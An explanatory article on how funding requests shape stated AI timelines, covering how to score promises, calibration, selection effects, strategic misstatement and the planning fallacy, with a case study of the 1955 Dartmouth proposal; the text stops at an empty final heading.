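# Funding proposals as forecasts: how the search for money has shaped promises about artificial intelligence

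## How a request for money can be read as a forecast

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) usually costs more than researchers can pay themselves, so they ask others for money. A funding document is any text that someone writes to obtain this money, such as a grant proposal, programme plan, investor presentation, share prospectus or donation appeal. Most of these texts describe something that does not exist yet, and many give a date for it or say how long it will take. That date or duration is the stated timeline, which may differ from what the writers privately expect.

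Readers have reason to doubt the forecasts in a funding proposal, because promising results sooner may bring in more money. But people who promise nonsense may find it hard to raise money again, which gives them a reason to be realistic. Neither argument settles much without a record of what people promised and what then happened.

A promise about technology also differs from a weather forecast because it can help make itself true by attracting money and people. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that new technologies get much of the momentum they need from expectations, especially before there is a product to show. One can still check whether a promise came true, but only after settling what kind of statement it was.

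### Three readings of one sentence

A hypothetical proposal from January 1986 reads: "With a grant of $4 million, we will build by December 1990 a program that transcribes telephone calls with at most one wrong word in twenty."

Read as a forecast, the sentence means that the authors expected to have such a program by the end of 1990. The forecast can be tested by checking whether they did.

A result promised in a funding proposal may instead be a target, which the team undertakes to aim for but does not necessarily expect to reach. The distinction is familiar in software engineering, where managers often ask for an "estimate" when they want a commitment. McConnell's *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation* defines a target as a statement of a desirable business objective, and points out that a target can be desirable, even mandatory, without being achievable. A team that gives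 itself a one in three chance of reducing errors to one word in twenty may be right to try. If it fails, that is the outcome it thought most likely, and its judgement was sound. A target should be judged by whether the team really worked towards it and how close it came.

An author can call any failed forecast a target afterwards, so the fair way to classify a statement is by what the funder could have understood at the time. Words like "goal" or "we aim to", or openly stated odds, suggest a target. A funder would reasonably read "we will", with no hint of doubt, as a forecast.

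The opening words of the invented sentence also allow it to be read as a conditional forecast, which applies only if something else happens, here the payment of $4 million. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) treats every plan as a conditional forecast that whoever carries it out will succeed. Accountants make a similar distinction. Under *Financial Forecasts and Projections*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors in the United States, a financial forecast presents what management expects, while a projection presents what it would expect under a hypothetical assumption, such as a bank granting a loan. If the funder paid only $1 million, the invented sentence would be neither right nor wrong, because the forecast was never tested. This reading is also open to abuse, since almost any failed project has some circumstance to blame, so only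 conditions written down beforehand should count.

### Scoring a promise

The same procedure works for a grant application from 1955 and a prospectus from 2026. The first step is to find four things in the text: the claim, its due date, the measure of success and the conditions. In the invented sentence, the claim is that this group will build a transcription program, so a rival's success would not count. The due date is the end of December 1990, the measure is one wrong word in twenty on telephone calls, and the condition is that the group receives the $4 million.

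Real texts are seldom this clear, so extracting a forecast from them takes judgement. Armstrong and Sotala, who worked from a database of 95 dated predictions about AI, advise looking for the most reasonable version of a claim that can be checked, without weakening a claim one favours or exaggerating one that one dislikes. It also helps to find the original source. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), traced the quotation and found that Minsky had denied saying it.

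Dates also need a convention. Armstrong and Sotala used the midpoint when a predictor gave a range, to get one central estimate per person. For a promise, the last date the wording allows is fairer, since a promise to deliver in "three to eight years" isn't broken until the eighth year is over. A period such as "within ten years" starts on the date of the document.

Each claim then gets one of four marks: met on time, met late, not met, or impossible to score. Early results count as on time. A claim that is not yet due gets no mark unless the result has already arrived. If a written condition was not met, the claim is impossible to score.

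Predictions that come true late should be graded separately, because it is easy to count them as correct. The futurist Ray Kurzweil is often said to have got 86% of 147 predictions right. Dan Luu, in a review of futurists' records, reports that this figure combines 115 correct predictions with 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Without those 12 the figure is 78%, even if the grading of the other 115 is accepted. Partly correct predictions raise a similar problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review whose authors grade their own predictions, lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. It is safest to judge forecasts by the measure their authors chose. For example, a program that gets one word in nine wrong has not met a promise of one in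 twenty, however impressive it is.

For results that did arrive, the slip is the actual date minus the stated date. If the transcription program reached its mark in June 1994, the slip is plus three and a half years, which means the promise was too optimistic. The slip is negative if the result came early.

For a promise that is still unmet, we know only the minimum delay, which grows every year. Leaving such promises out makes the people who made them look more accurate than they were. Suppose three results were due in December 2000. One arrived two years late, another six years late, and the third is still missing in December 2026. The average delay of the two finished cases is four years. Counting the third at its minimum of 26 years raises the average to more than eleven, and the true figure can only be higher. The median remains six years however late the third result is, so it is the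 better summary when some promises are still unmet.

Recent promises carry the opposite risk. Of several results promised for 2030, only those that came early can have their promised and actual dates compared by late 2026. Scoring only these would make the promises as a group look too cautious.

The length of the original promise also matters, since a three-year delay is a larger error on a two-year project than on a thirty-year one. The evidence is mixed on whether distant dates are harder to predict. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) found that shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. Open Philanthropy found no clear relation between range and accuracy in its own predictions about grants, perhaps because its staff made long-range predictions only where the outcome looked predictable.

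Vague promises are the biggest problem with any such record. Muehlhauser (2019), *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, sets a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 beside a 1964 forecast that automation would by then have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Anyone can check the first, but it is unclear whether a chess program, or a program that does well only on IQ tests, would satisfy the second. Vagueness does no harm when every sensible reading gives the same verdict, but often the readings disagree. Outsiders also can't check some precise claims, because the evidence is private. The record is therefore a little unfair to people who write plainly, since vague writers can't be shown to be wrong. Any tally of hits and misses should include the number of promises that nobody could score.

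### Calibration

One broken promise proves little about the person who made it, because somebody who is 80% sure should be wrong one time in five. A set of such statements can be judged by its calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen.

Suppose a funder has ten finished projects whose leaders each gave themselves an 80% chance of success. If the leaders were well calibrated, about eight projects should have succeeded. Six successes would not be surprising, because perfectly calibrated leaders would do that badly or worse about 12% of the time if the projects are independent. Five or fewer would happen only about 3% of the time, so the funder could reasonably suspect overconfidence. If five of the ten succeeded, the funder should read the next "80%" from similar people on similar work as something nearer to 50%. Making this adjustment requires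 a record of comparable promises.

Calibration is only part of accuracy. Someone who says 50% about everything will be perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, but their forecasts won't help anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25. The ten project leaders would score 0.16 with eight successes and 0.34 with five, which is worse than if they had all said 50%.

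In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century and wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). The book's wording leaves some doubt about how sure Kahn and Wiener were, but Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. Some of the misses may only have been late, since the panel's scale included a grade of "Not Yet".

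Open Philanthropy's staff can attach predictions to the internal write-up that recommends a grant, each with a probability, a claim, a date and a space for the later verdict. According to *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), they had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, of which 1,345 had come due and 743 had been scored as true or false. Calibration was reasonable overall, and the Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than guessing. Predictions made with more than 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were only eight of them. The people who made the predictions usually also scored them. These forecasts come from the funder rather than the applicant, but an officer who wants a grant approved also has a reason to make it sound promising.

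Applicants rarely put a probability on their promises. For most funding documents, readers can therefore count the promises that were kept and measure delays, but they cannot judge calibration without guessing how confident an applicant was in writing that something "will" happen.

### Who reads these documents

A reader's ability to test a promise before paying depends a good deal on whether they can question its author. Under the PCAOB standard, people negotiating directly with a company may receive projections because they can ask about the assumptions, while people who cannot ask should get a forecast, with a projection at most as a supplement.

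A foundation officer reading a grant proposal is in the stronger position because the officer can ask questions, consult other experts, and check what came of the last grant before renewing it. Government research agencies can do the same. DARPA, the US defence research agency, assesses every proposed programme using eight questions devised by George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977. The questions, listed in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, include how much the work will cost, how long it will take, and what the mid-term and final "exams" will be. Honest answers to these would supply most of what the scoring procedure needs.

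Legislatures and ministries more often read programme plans, which cover many projects and may come from an agency with its own budget to defend. Few legislators can judge the technical claims themselves. They can question officials, withhold the next year's money or order an outside review.

Private investors see presentations and can bargain over terms, and a large one can send its own engineers. Buyers of newly listed shares have only the prospectus and other public information. American law affects what that information includes. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, companies already listed have some protection from private lawsuits over statements about the future, for instance when they attach meaningful warnings or when the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. This protection does not cover initial public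 offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. The law also imposes no duty to update a forward-looking statement, so a company can leave a predicted date in place long after it has stopped believing it.

Companies that go public through a first-time share sale do not publish projections because the liability risk is too great, according to Rose (2022) in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*. At the time, companies that went public by merging with a listed shell company routinely did. Prospectuses do contain many warnings. The AI company Anthropic's has 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. One of Anthropic's risk factors is that its own technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk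 factors include human extinction*. A warning that something could happen can't be scored as a forecast if it gives no date or probability.

Individual donors are usually in the worst position to check the forecast in an appeal. They can compare the appeal with the organisation's earlier appeals and published work, but they seldom have any say over milestones. A donor who gives millions, however, can act much like a foundation.

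### A short chronology

In 1955 a group of researchers proposed a summer workshop on AI, held at Dartmouth College in 1956. In 1966 an advisory committee in the United States saw no prospect of useful machine translation of general scientific text, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1973 James Lighthill's report gave the British government grounds to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Funding returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. Japan announced its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1981, and DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983. Muehlhauser recounts that in 1984, while spending was still rising, senior researchers warned one another of a coming "AI winter". The Japanese project ended in 1992 and the American one in 1993. By October 2026,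 when Anthropic's prospectus became public, AI companies were seeking money from stock-market investors.

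## Why funding might shorten stated timelines

Money could make the dates in funding documents too early in at least four ways. Funders may pick the most optimistic of many honest proposals. Applicants may state dates they do not believe, or they may sincerely believe dates that are too early. An early promise may also constrain later proposals. All four can happen at once, but they rest on different assumptions and leave different evidence.

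### Selection among honest proposals

Suppose ten teams apply for money to build the same machine. Each would need 20 years, but nobody knows this. Every team makes an honest estimate, with no tendency to be too high or too low. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 years, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 15 and 25 years. The funder picks the team with the shortest estimate.

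That shortest estimate will be about 12.3 years on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who always picks the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a table from their paper in which the expected disappointment with ten equally good options is 1.54 standard deviations, or 7.7 years here. The gap grows with the number of teams, though more and more slowly, from a little over four years with three teams to about ten years with thirty.

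All ten teams were honest, and estimates like theirs average 20 years. But an outsider who followed the winning project would see it finish nearly eight years late and might well suspect exaggeration. The cause is a selection effect, a bias that arises because funders choose, or people notice, the most optimistic proposals.

The argument does not depend on a bell curve or on equally good teams. Call the team with the shortest estimate the winner, and the team that would really finish first the fastest team. The winner's estimate is no longer than the fastest team's, and the winner's true time is no shorter than the fastest team's. The winner's estimate minus its true time is therefore at most the same difference for the fastest team, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. So the winner's promise is, on average, either accurate or too short.

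Real teams differ, so suppose the true times also vary around 20 years, again with a standard deviation of 5. This raises the standard deviation of the estimates to √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 years, and the shortest of ten now averages about 9.1 years. Half of the variance comes from real differences between teams, so on average half of the winner's apparent lead is real, and the winner needs about 14.6 years. The project runs about five and a half years late, but the funder still chose well, because a team picked at random would have needed 20 years on average.

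A funder who understands this can correct a stated time by shrinking it towards the average:

expected time = average + w × (stated time − average)

The weight w is the variance of the true times divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. Here it is 25/(25 + 25), or one half, so the funder should expect 14.6 years when a team states 9.1, and 25 years when a team states 30. If the true times were the same for every team, w would be zero and the funder should expect 20 years whatever a team stated.

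As Ben-Haim notes, it is hard to know where to get these numbers. A funder of roads can look up how long earlier roads took, but the first machine of its kind has no such record. Averaging the applicants' own estimates helps only if their errors are independent. If all ten teams overestimate how fast computers will improve, their average is too short as well. Selection then explains less of the error, because all the proposals share part of it. Even with good data, no single correction is always best. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a comparison of statistical methods, found that the best choice depends on how much the options differ.

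Big differences between teams weaken the effect. If three teams truly need 15, 20 and 25 years and their errors again have a standard deviation of 5, the chosen estimate is about 2.7 years too short. The figures in Smith and Winkler's original paper imply 1.1 years, but their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) attributes those figures to an error in their simulation.

Choosing the projects with the best forecasts can produce persistent cost overruns even if the forecasters are honest. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, had argued that honest errors would scatter around zero, so persistent overruns on roads and railways must have another cause, which he took to be deception. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) challenged this argument with a simulation in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. They took 461 projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport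 plan, treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors and selected the 100 projects that then looked best. With errors of 30%, the selected projects' costs and benefits were each about 15% worse than forecast. With errors of 50%, they were around 30% worse. Average overruns in 21 studies of real projects ranged from 0 to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of that size. The simulation can't establish that selection caused the real overruns, and Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of deception too.

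They also found that the bias is larger when the funder is stricter, because only proposals with the most flattering errors clear a higher bar. The bias arises even if the forecast is only one influence on the funder's decision. Much of the selection happens before a funder sees anything, since people drop most ideas without writing them up. A similar selection problem affects AI forecasts even without a funder. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field, and that those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to say so in public.

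### Strategic misstatement

Strategic misstatement means stating a shorter timeline than one believes because it brings in money. A small model shows how far a rational applicant would go. The applicant believes the work will take b years and writes s years. The grant is worth V, and p(s) is the chance of getting it, which falls as the stated time rises. The number k measures how costly it is to be wrong, whether through fines, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. The applicant chooses s to maximise

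V·p(s) − (k/2)(b − s)²

Because of the square, a small exaggeration costs very little and a large one a great deal. At the best choice of s, shaving off a little more time would gain exactly as much as it cost. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

V·p′(s) + k(b − s) = 0, and therefore b − s = −V·p′(s)/k

Here p′(s) is the change in the chance of funding for each extra year in the stated timeline, a negative number. Suppose the grant is worth 10 (in millions of dollars), each extra year lowers the chance by three percentage points (p′ = −0.03), and k is 0.1. The applicant then takes 10 × 0.03/0.1 = 3 years off the honest figure. This raises the chance of funding by nine percentage points, which is worth 0.9, and costs 0.45. Taking off six years would gain 1.8 and cost 1.8, so the applicant would gain nothing overall.

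Only the applicant can observe b, so in practice any outside penalty depends on when the result arrives. The answer stays the same if b is the number of years the applicant expects on average and the penalty grows with the square of the gap between the stated and actual dates. Uncertainty about the outcome then adds the same amount to the expected penalty for every date the applicant could state.

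On this account, stated timelines should be shortest where grants are large, funders strongly prefer early results and nobody checks the forecasts afterwards. If the date doesn't affect the funding decision, the applicant has no reason to give an earlier one than they believe.

When k is zero, the formula breaks down, because nothing stops the applicant from promising the result tomorrow. Economists call such promises cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker and that the listener cannot verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when both sides understand the situation, a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can reveal only a broad range in which the truth lies.

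A standard example from Wolitzky's MIT lecture *Cheap Talk* (2024) can be put in terms of money. Suppose projects deserve between $0 and $10 million, with all amounts equally likely, and every applicant wants $1 million more than the project deserves. If the funder trusted exact figures, every applicant would add $1 million, so exact figures cannot be credible. At most two messages can be: "small", from projects that deserve less than $3 million, and "large", from the rest. The funder pays the average of each range, $1.5 million or $6.5 million. An applicant whose project deserves $3 million wants $4 million, which is equally far from both payments, so no applicant gains by switching messages. If applicants wanted at least $2.5 million more than their projects deserved, the funder would learn nothing from their messages. The funder also learns nothing when applicants just want approval, however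 good or bad their projects are. A reader may therefore learn no more than "fairly soon" from a proposal that names June 1990.

Most funding documents fall somewhere between talk that carries no penalty for lying and sworn testimony. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added a penalty for lying to Crawford and Sobel's model and found that almost everyone exaggerates, while the listener expects this and discounts the claims. In the example above, if all applicants take off three years, the funder adds three years back. An honest applicant who writes "ten years" is then treated as someone who needs thirteen, and the chance of funding falls by nine points, so everyone has to keep exaggerating even though the funder isn't fooled. In Kartik's model, the strongest candidates also bunch together on the boldest claims, because there is a limit to how bold a claim can be.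 With timelines, many proposals would name the same very short period.

A promise in an old proposal may score badly as a forecast even though the funder never took its date literally.

### Sincere overoptimism

An applicant may also believe a timeline that is too short. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who named the planning fallacy, described it in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report paid for by DARPA. They wrote that scientists and writers are notorious for underestimating how long a project will take, even after repeatedly missing earlier schedules. They attributed this to planners thinking through the steps of the project in front of them and neglecting how long similar projects took. Each possible setback looks unlikely, so planners leave it out, but ten independent setbacks with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one. Planners who add some slack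 usually add too little, because they start from the original figure and don't adjust it enough.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students near the end of their honours theses when they would hand them in. On average the students said 33.9 days, and those who finished took 55.5. Four had still not finished when the records closed two semesters later, so the true average was longer. Fewer than a third met their best estimate, and fewer than half met the date they gave assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could. Students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77), so a funder could have used the predictions to rank the students, but not to plan a budget.

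None of these students needed a grant. If AI researchers are like them, funding documents would contain dates that are too early even if money had no influence on what anyone wrote. Funding becomes a cause only if researchers come to believe what it pays them to believe, which psychologists call motivated belief. There is some evidence that this happens. People who expect a tax refund, or another payment for finishing a task quickly, predict earlier finishing times than people who expect none. Simmons and Massey (2012) found that sports fans were much more likely than neutral participants to predict a win for the fans' favourite team, even when large incentives were at stake. Many of the optimists seemed to believe what they predicted. A laboratory director is in a rather different position from a sports fan, but has more at stake and learns of mistakes much later.

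Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, argue that honest error is common where people rarely face the same problem twice or learn slowly how their forecasts turned out. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. Company founders mostly do not get this practice, and a third of them consider their success certain although more than 80% of such ventures fail. A researcher who promises a new kind of machine in twenty years may find out only once in a career whether such a forecast was right.

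Higher penalties do little about this. In the model of misstatement, k affects the gap between what applicants believe and what they write. A large enough penalty makes them write what they believe, even if that belief is wrong. Kahneman and Tversky observed that the planning fallacy often persists even when underestimating a project costs the planner money.

### Escalation at renewal

Large research programmes seldom get all their money at once. After a few years the team has to ask for more, and the funder can compare the new proposal with the old one. Giving a later date for the same goal then looks like an admission of failure, especially if rival teams are keeping to their own dates.

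In 2000, the applicant from the earlier example believes the work will take 13 years and promises it in 10. By 2003 the problem has turned out to be harder, and the team privately expects to finish in 2016. A new applicant with the same belief would promise 2013. But the team promised 2010 in its first proposal, and if it has to repeat that date in the renewal, it is now understating by six years instead of three. With a squared penalty, the team now expects to be penalized four times as much for being wrong. It may still prefer this to losing the grant immediately.

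Promises escalate only if the funder remembers the earlier ones and treats a revision as worse news than an unrealistic date. A funder who rewarded candid revisions would remove most of the pressure. Where the pressure exists, the due date is likely to stay fixed while the work falls behind, and the error is likely to grow with each renewal, even if the first proposal was honest. Teams can also keep the date and quietly change the promise, for instance by dropping a hard measure of success or moving to an easier problem. Or they can offer something grander to make up for what is late, and some AI researchers later described feeling pressure to do this.

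A fixed date does not prove such pressure, however, because people who revise an estimate tend to stay too close to their first number. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a RAND Corporation study of 44 chemical plants that used new processes. On average, the plants cost more than twice the initial estimates, and managers were still underestimating the total at every later stage of planning and construction. The managers may simply have adjusted too little from their first figure.

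### Forces in the other direction

Reputation is the most obvious reason for caution. A team that expects to apply again has more to lose from a missed date, which the model represents as a larger k. If k rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the three-year understatement shrinks to nine months. But reputation encourages caution only if the outcome arrives while the people who made the forecast are still there to be judged on it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that a large infrastructure project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from planning to operation, while politicians face voters about every four. A research group that needs a renewal in three years has a similar reason to set a bold twenty-year goal while keeping its three-year milestones cautious.

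Funders can also impose penalties directly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe rules under which Britain's transport department made local authorities pay at least half of any cost increase within a set allowance, and everything beyond it. If funders penalize lateness but don't reward speed, applicants may state later dates than they actually expect. Penalties are harder to use in research, because a team can fail through bad luck on a project that deserved the money, and the applicants most willing to accept a penalty may be the ones who most underestimate the task.

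The department also added a standard percentage to forecast costs, based on what had happened to earlier projects. For a funder willing to accept an even chance of an overrun, the addition was 15% for roads and 40% for railways. Such corrections make budgets more realistic, but as Eliasson and Fosgerau note, adding the same percentage to every project leaves their ranking unchanged, so the project with the most flattering forecast still wins. Applicants who know the percentage in advance still gain by understating their costs.

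Payment by milestone changes the applicant's calculation more, because a team that wins the grant gets its money only if it delivers on time. Suppose a five-year promise has a 50% chance of winning the contract and a 40% chance of success, which makes a 20% chance of payment. If an eight-year promise has only a 41% chance of winning but an 80% chance of success, the chance of payment is 33%, so the team does better to promise the later date.

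However, milestones reward easy targets as well as honest dates. If a modest demonstration and a real breakthrough earn the same payment, a sensible team will propose the demonstration. It will then keep many of its promises, some of them early, but its record will be weak evidence that it can forecast anything difficult. When a programme has met all its milestones and missed its main goal, the milestones may have been chosen because they were easy.

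### Telling the causes apart

A missed date shows that a promise was too optimistic, but not why. If a team promised a result in 9 years, privately expected it to take 12 and took 18, then three years of the nine-year slip were misstatement and six were mistaken belief. Some of those six may come from selection, if the funder chose this team because it had underestimated the time by more than its rivals had. The rest could come from the ordinary planning fallacy, or from the prospect of funding making the team more optimistic. An observer who has only the proposal and the outcome can calculate the total slip but not how much each cause contributed.

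Comparisons can do better, since the causes leave different patterns.

| Cause | All proposals, including rejected ones | Private dates compared with public ones | Effect of having money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among honest proposals | Accurate on average | Same | None before the funder chooses |
| Strategic misstatement | Too short | Private dates are later | Shorter stated dates |
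| Ordinary planning fallacy | Too short | Same | None |
| Motivated belief | Too short | Same | Shorter dates, sincerely held |
| Escalation | Renewals are too short | Private dates are later, unless the team still believes the old one | Grows with each renewal |

Comparing funded with rejected proposals would be the best test of selection, but most rejected projects never go ahead, so nobody learns how long they would have taken. Eliasson and Fosgerau had to simulate forecast errors because they had no database of forecasts and outcomes for both groups. Some rejected teams find money elsewhere, but they are probably not typical. The stated dates can still be compared without outcomes. If funded proposals give dates for results no earlier than those in rejected proposals of similar quality, then early dates do not seem to help win grants, and both selection and deliberate shading become less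 plausible.

The most direct way to detect misstatement is to compare a proposal with what the same person said privately about the same result at about the same time. A letter to a colleague that gives a later date than the proposal is good evidence of misstatement, unless the proposal presented its date as a target. A letter that gives the same date rules out deliberate misstatement, but the wish for funding may still have influenced what the researcher believed. Comparisons between different groups of people provide weaker evidence. AI Impacts found that surveys gave somewhat later dates for human-level AI than public statements did, by less than a decade at a rough estimate, but people who make public statements may simply be more optimistic than those who answer surveys.

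The third comparison, between people with and without money at stake, is fair only if both groups are planning their own work. A laboratory's forecast might differ from a disinterested outsider's even if funding had no effect. In a further experiment by Buehler and colleagues, which involved no grant, people underestimated how long their own work would take, while observers overestimated how long other people would take.

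Railways and roads come close to such a test. Rail projects typically compete with one another for grants from a limited national budget, while road agencies usually receive a block of money to divide up themselves. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, cost overruns are about twice as large for rail, and planned railways on average attract half the passengers forecast, while road forecasts show no such bias. This fits the idea that competition for money distorts forecasts, but it would also fit honest selection, which gets worse as competition gets tougher. Planners' greater practice with roads could also contribute to the difference. A study of 234 projects that recorded the stated causes of inaccurate traffic forecasts provides stronger evidence of distortion. Deliberate slanting was a main stated cause for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects, a difference that neither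 selection nor lack of practice would explain.

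## The 1955 Dartmouth proposal

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of research on intelligent machines. McCarthy was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, where the group would meet. Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. Rochester managed information research at IBM and had helped design its 701 computer, and Shannon, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had founded information theory. The four dated their typescript 31 August 1955 and proposed "a 2 month, 10 man study" for the following summer. The proposal contains the first known use of the term "artificial intelligence".

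The authors named seven topics. The first was how to program computers, since they thought the main obstacle was a lack of good programs rather than of powerful machines. The others were getting a computer to use language, finding how networks of simulated neurons could form concepts, measuring how much calculation a problem needs, building machines that improve themselves, forming abstractions from sensory data, and using controlled randomness to produce creative thinking. They set no common task. Each participant would say beforehand what he wanted to work on, and the group would spend the two months in seminars, individual work and informal small groups.

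McCarthy and his colleagues wanted the Rockefeller Foundation to pay six academics and two graduate students. They expected Bell and IBM to keep paying their own employees, Shannon and Rochester, who would bring the group to ten.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Six salaries of $1,200 | $7,200 |
| Two salaries of $700 for graduate students | $1,400 |
| Travel and rent for eight people, averaging $300 | $2,400 |
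| Secretary, duplicating and organisation | $850 |
| Additional travel | $600 |
| Contingencies | $550 |
| Printed total | $13,500 |

The lines add up to only $13,000, but $13,500 is the sum the foundation considered. The budget contains nothing for computer time.

### The foundation's answer

McCarthy had first approached the foundation in February 1955, according to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, a history based on participants' notes and the foundation's file. In June he and Shannon met Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, to discuss what kind of proposal might succeed. Morison was very unsure whether there would be money for something so visionary.

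On 30 November Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks, 56% of the amount requested. In his letter, now at the Rockefeller Archive Center, he explained that colleagues found the new field challenging for the long run but "difficult to grasp very clearly". He wrote that this justified "a modest gamble", but that people were hesitant to risk a substantial amount. The offer came to $1,500 a week, close to the rate requested, so Morison had mainly shortened the project.

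Even the full request would have been small for his division. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1956* lists $10,000 for research on the neurophysiology of yoga, $50,000 for a study of intelligence and emotion in dogs, and $350,000 for genetics at Indiana University.

### What the authors promised

In a statement about his own research, Minsky hoped to have a model of a machine almost ready to program by summer 1956. The machine would build an internal model of its surroundings and try out actions there first. Hertog, in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*, quotes Minsky's hope as a sign of McCarthy's confidence, and writes that the four men wanted to gather experts to "help create the thinking machine". The article reflects a common retelling, in which the four men promised to build a thinking machine in one summer.

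The part the four wrote together is more modest. They conjectured, without giving a date, that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They planned to try to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. Their only joint forecast was that a well-chosen group, working together for a summer, could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems.

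The individual statements are more cautious still. Rochester wanted a machine that showed originality, either by copying the brain or by writing programs for problems that need originality. He thought either approach would probably work eventually, but did not know "how many years or generations it would take". Shannon proposed to start with simple environments and work up in easy stages, and warned that he might not be able to stay for the full two months. The 2006 reprint of the proposal in *AI Magazine* omits these statements and the budget, so its readers miss the best evidence against the retelling. Part of that evidence is that the budget includes no computer time, which the group would have needed if they had expected to finish a thinking machine by August.

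Some of the proposal's reputation may come from the bolder predictions, with deadlines, that Minsky and the economist Herbert Simon made between 1957 and 1970.

### The summer of 1956

In May 1956 McCarthy sent Morison a list of eleven participants. Six were to stay for the whole period, three for four weeks and two for two weeks. Over eight weeks, that would have made 64 weeks of work. The meeting lasted about eight weeks, from 18 June to 17 August, although the grant was for five. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, a young researcher from a New York technical firm, stayed throughout. Trenchard More, who came in Rochester's place, attended for three weeks. Together, these four contributed about 27 weeks of work. Solomonoff's list of attendees has sixteen other entries, but many participants stayed for a day or less, and between three and eight people attended a typical session.

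The participants never found a joint project. On 7 August, with ten days left, McCarthy asked the others about working on chess. According to Solomonoff's notes, Rochester would go along if there was nothing better, Shannon doubted that chess had much to do with the problem, and Minsky was "very much against" it and preferred his own idea of a machine that proved theorems in geometry.

The most advanced work at the meeting had begun elsewhere. Simon and Allen Newell, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, had developed the Logic Theory Machine with their colleague J. C. Shaw. The program searched for proofs in symbolic logic, using rules of thumb to avoid trying every possibility. Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that learned to play checkers. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a recollection kept in the SAILDART archive of computer files, McCarthy wrote that nobody else had results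 from actual programs, and that he and Minsky "had theories".

Some new work did come out of the summer. Solomonoff wrote 175 pages of notes on how a machine could learn to predict, and circulated a paper based on them. Minsky later said that Solomonoff's ideas had completely replaced his own earlier neural network approach. A remark by McCarthy also helped lead Solomonoff to algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction that gives more weight to shorter explanations. Rochester took up Minsky's geometry idea, and his IBM colleague Herbert Gelernter had a working theorem prover by 1959. McCarthy took from Newell, Simon and Shaw the idea of programs that manipulate lists of symbols, which led to his programming language Lisp in 1958.

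People who attended the meeting had different opinions of it. More's notes were positive. Solomonoff wrote that the project "wasn't very suggestive" and that he had learned how poor most thinking in the field was, but he thought its researchers might eventually invent a thinking machine by working on increasingly interesting special problems. McCarthy, in SAILDART, called the direct scientific result meagre, though perhaps no more so than at many conferences. People who received a mailing list after the summer were promised a report on the project, but McCarthy recalled that nobody wrote one. When he sent Morison a copy of Solomonoff's paper in November 1956, Morison replied that the foundation was pleased to see some of the ideas worked out so fully.

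### Scoring the claims

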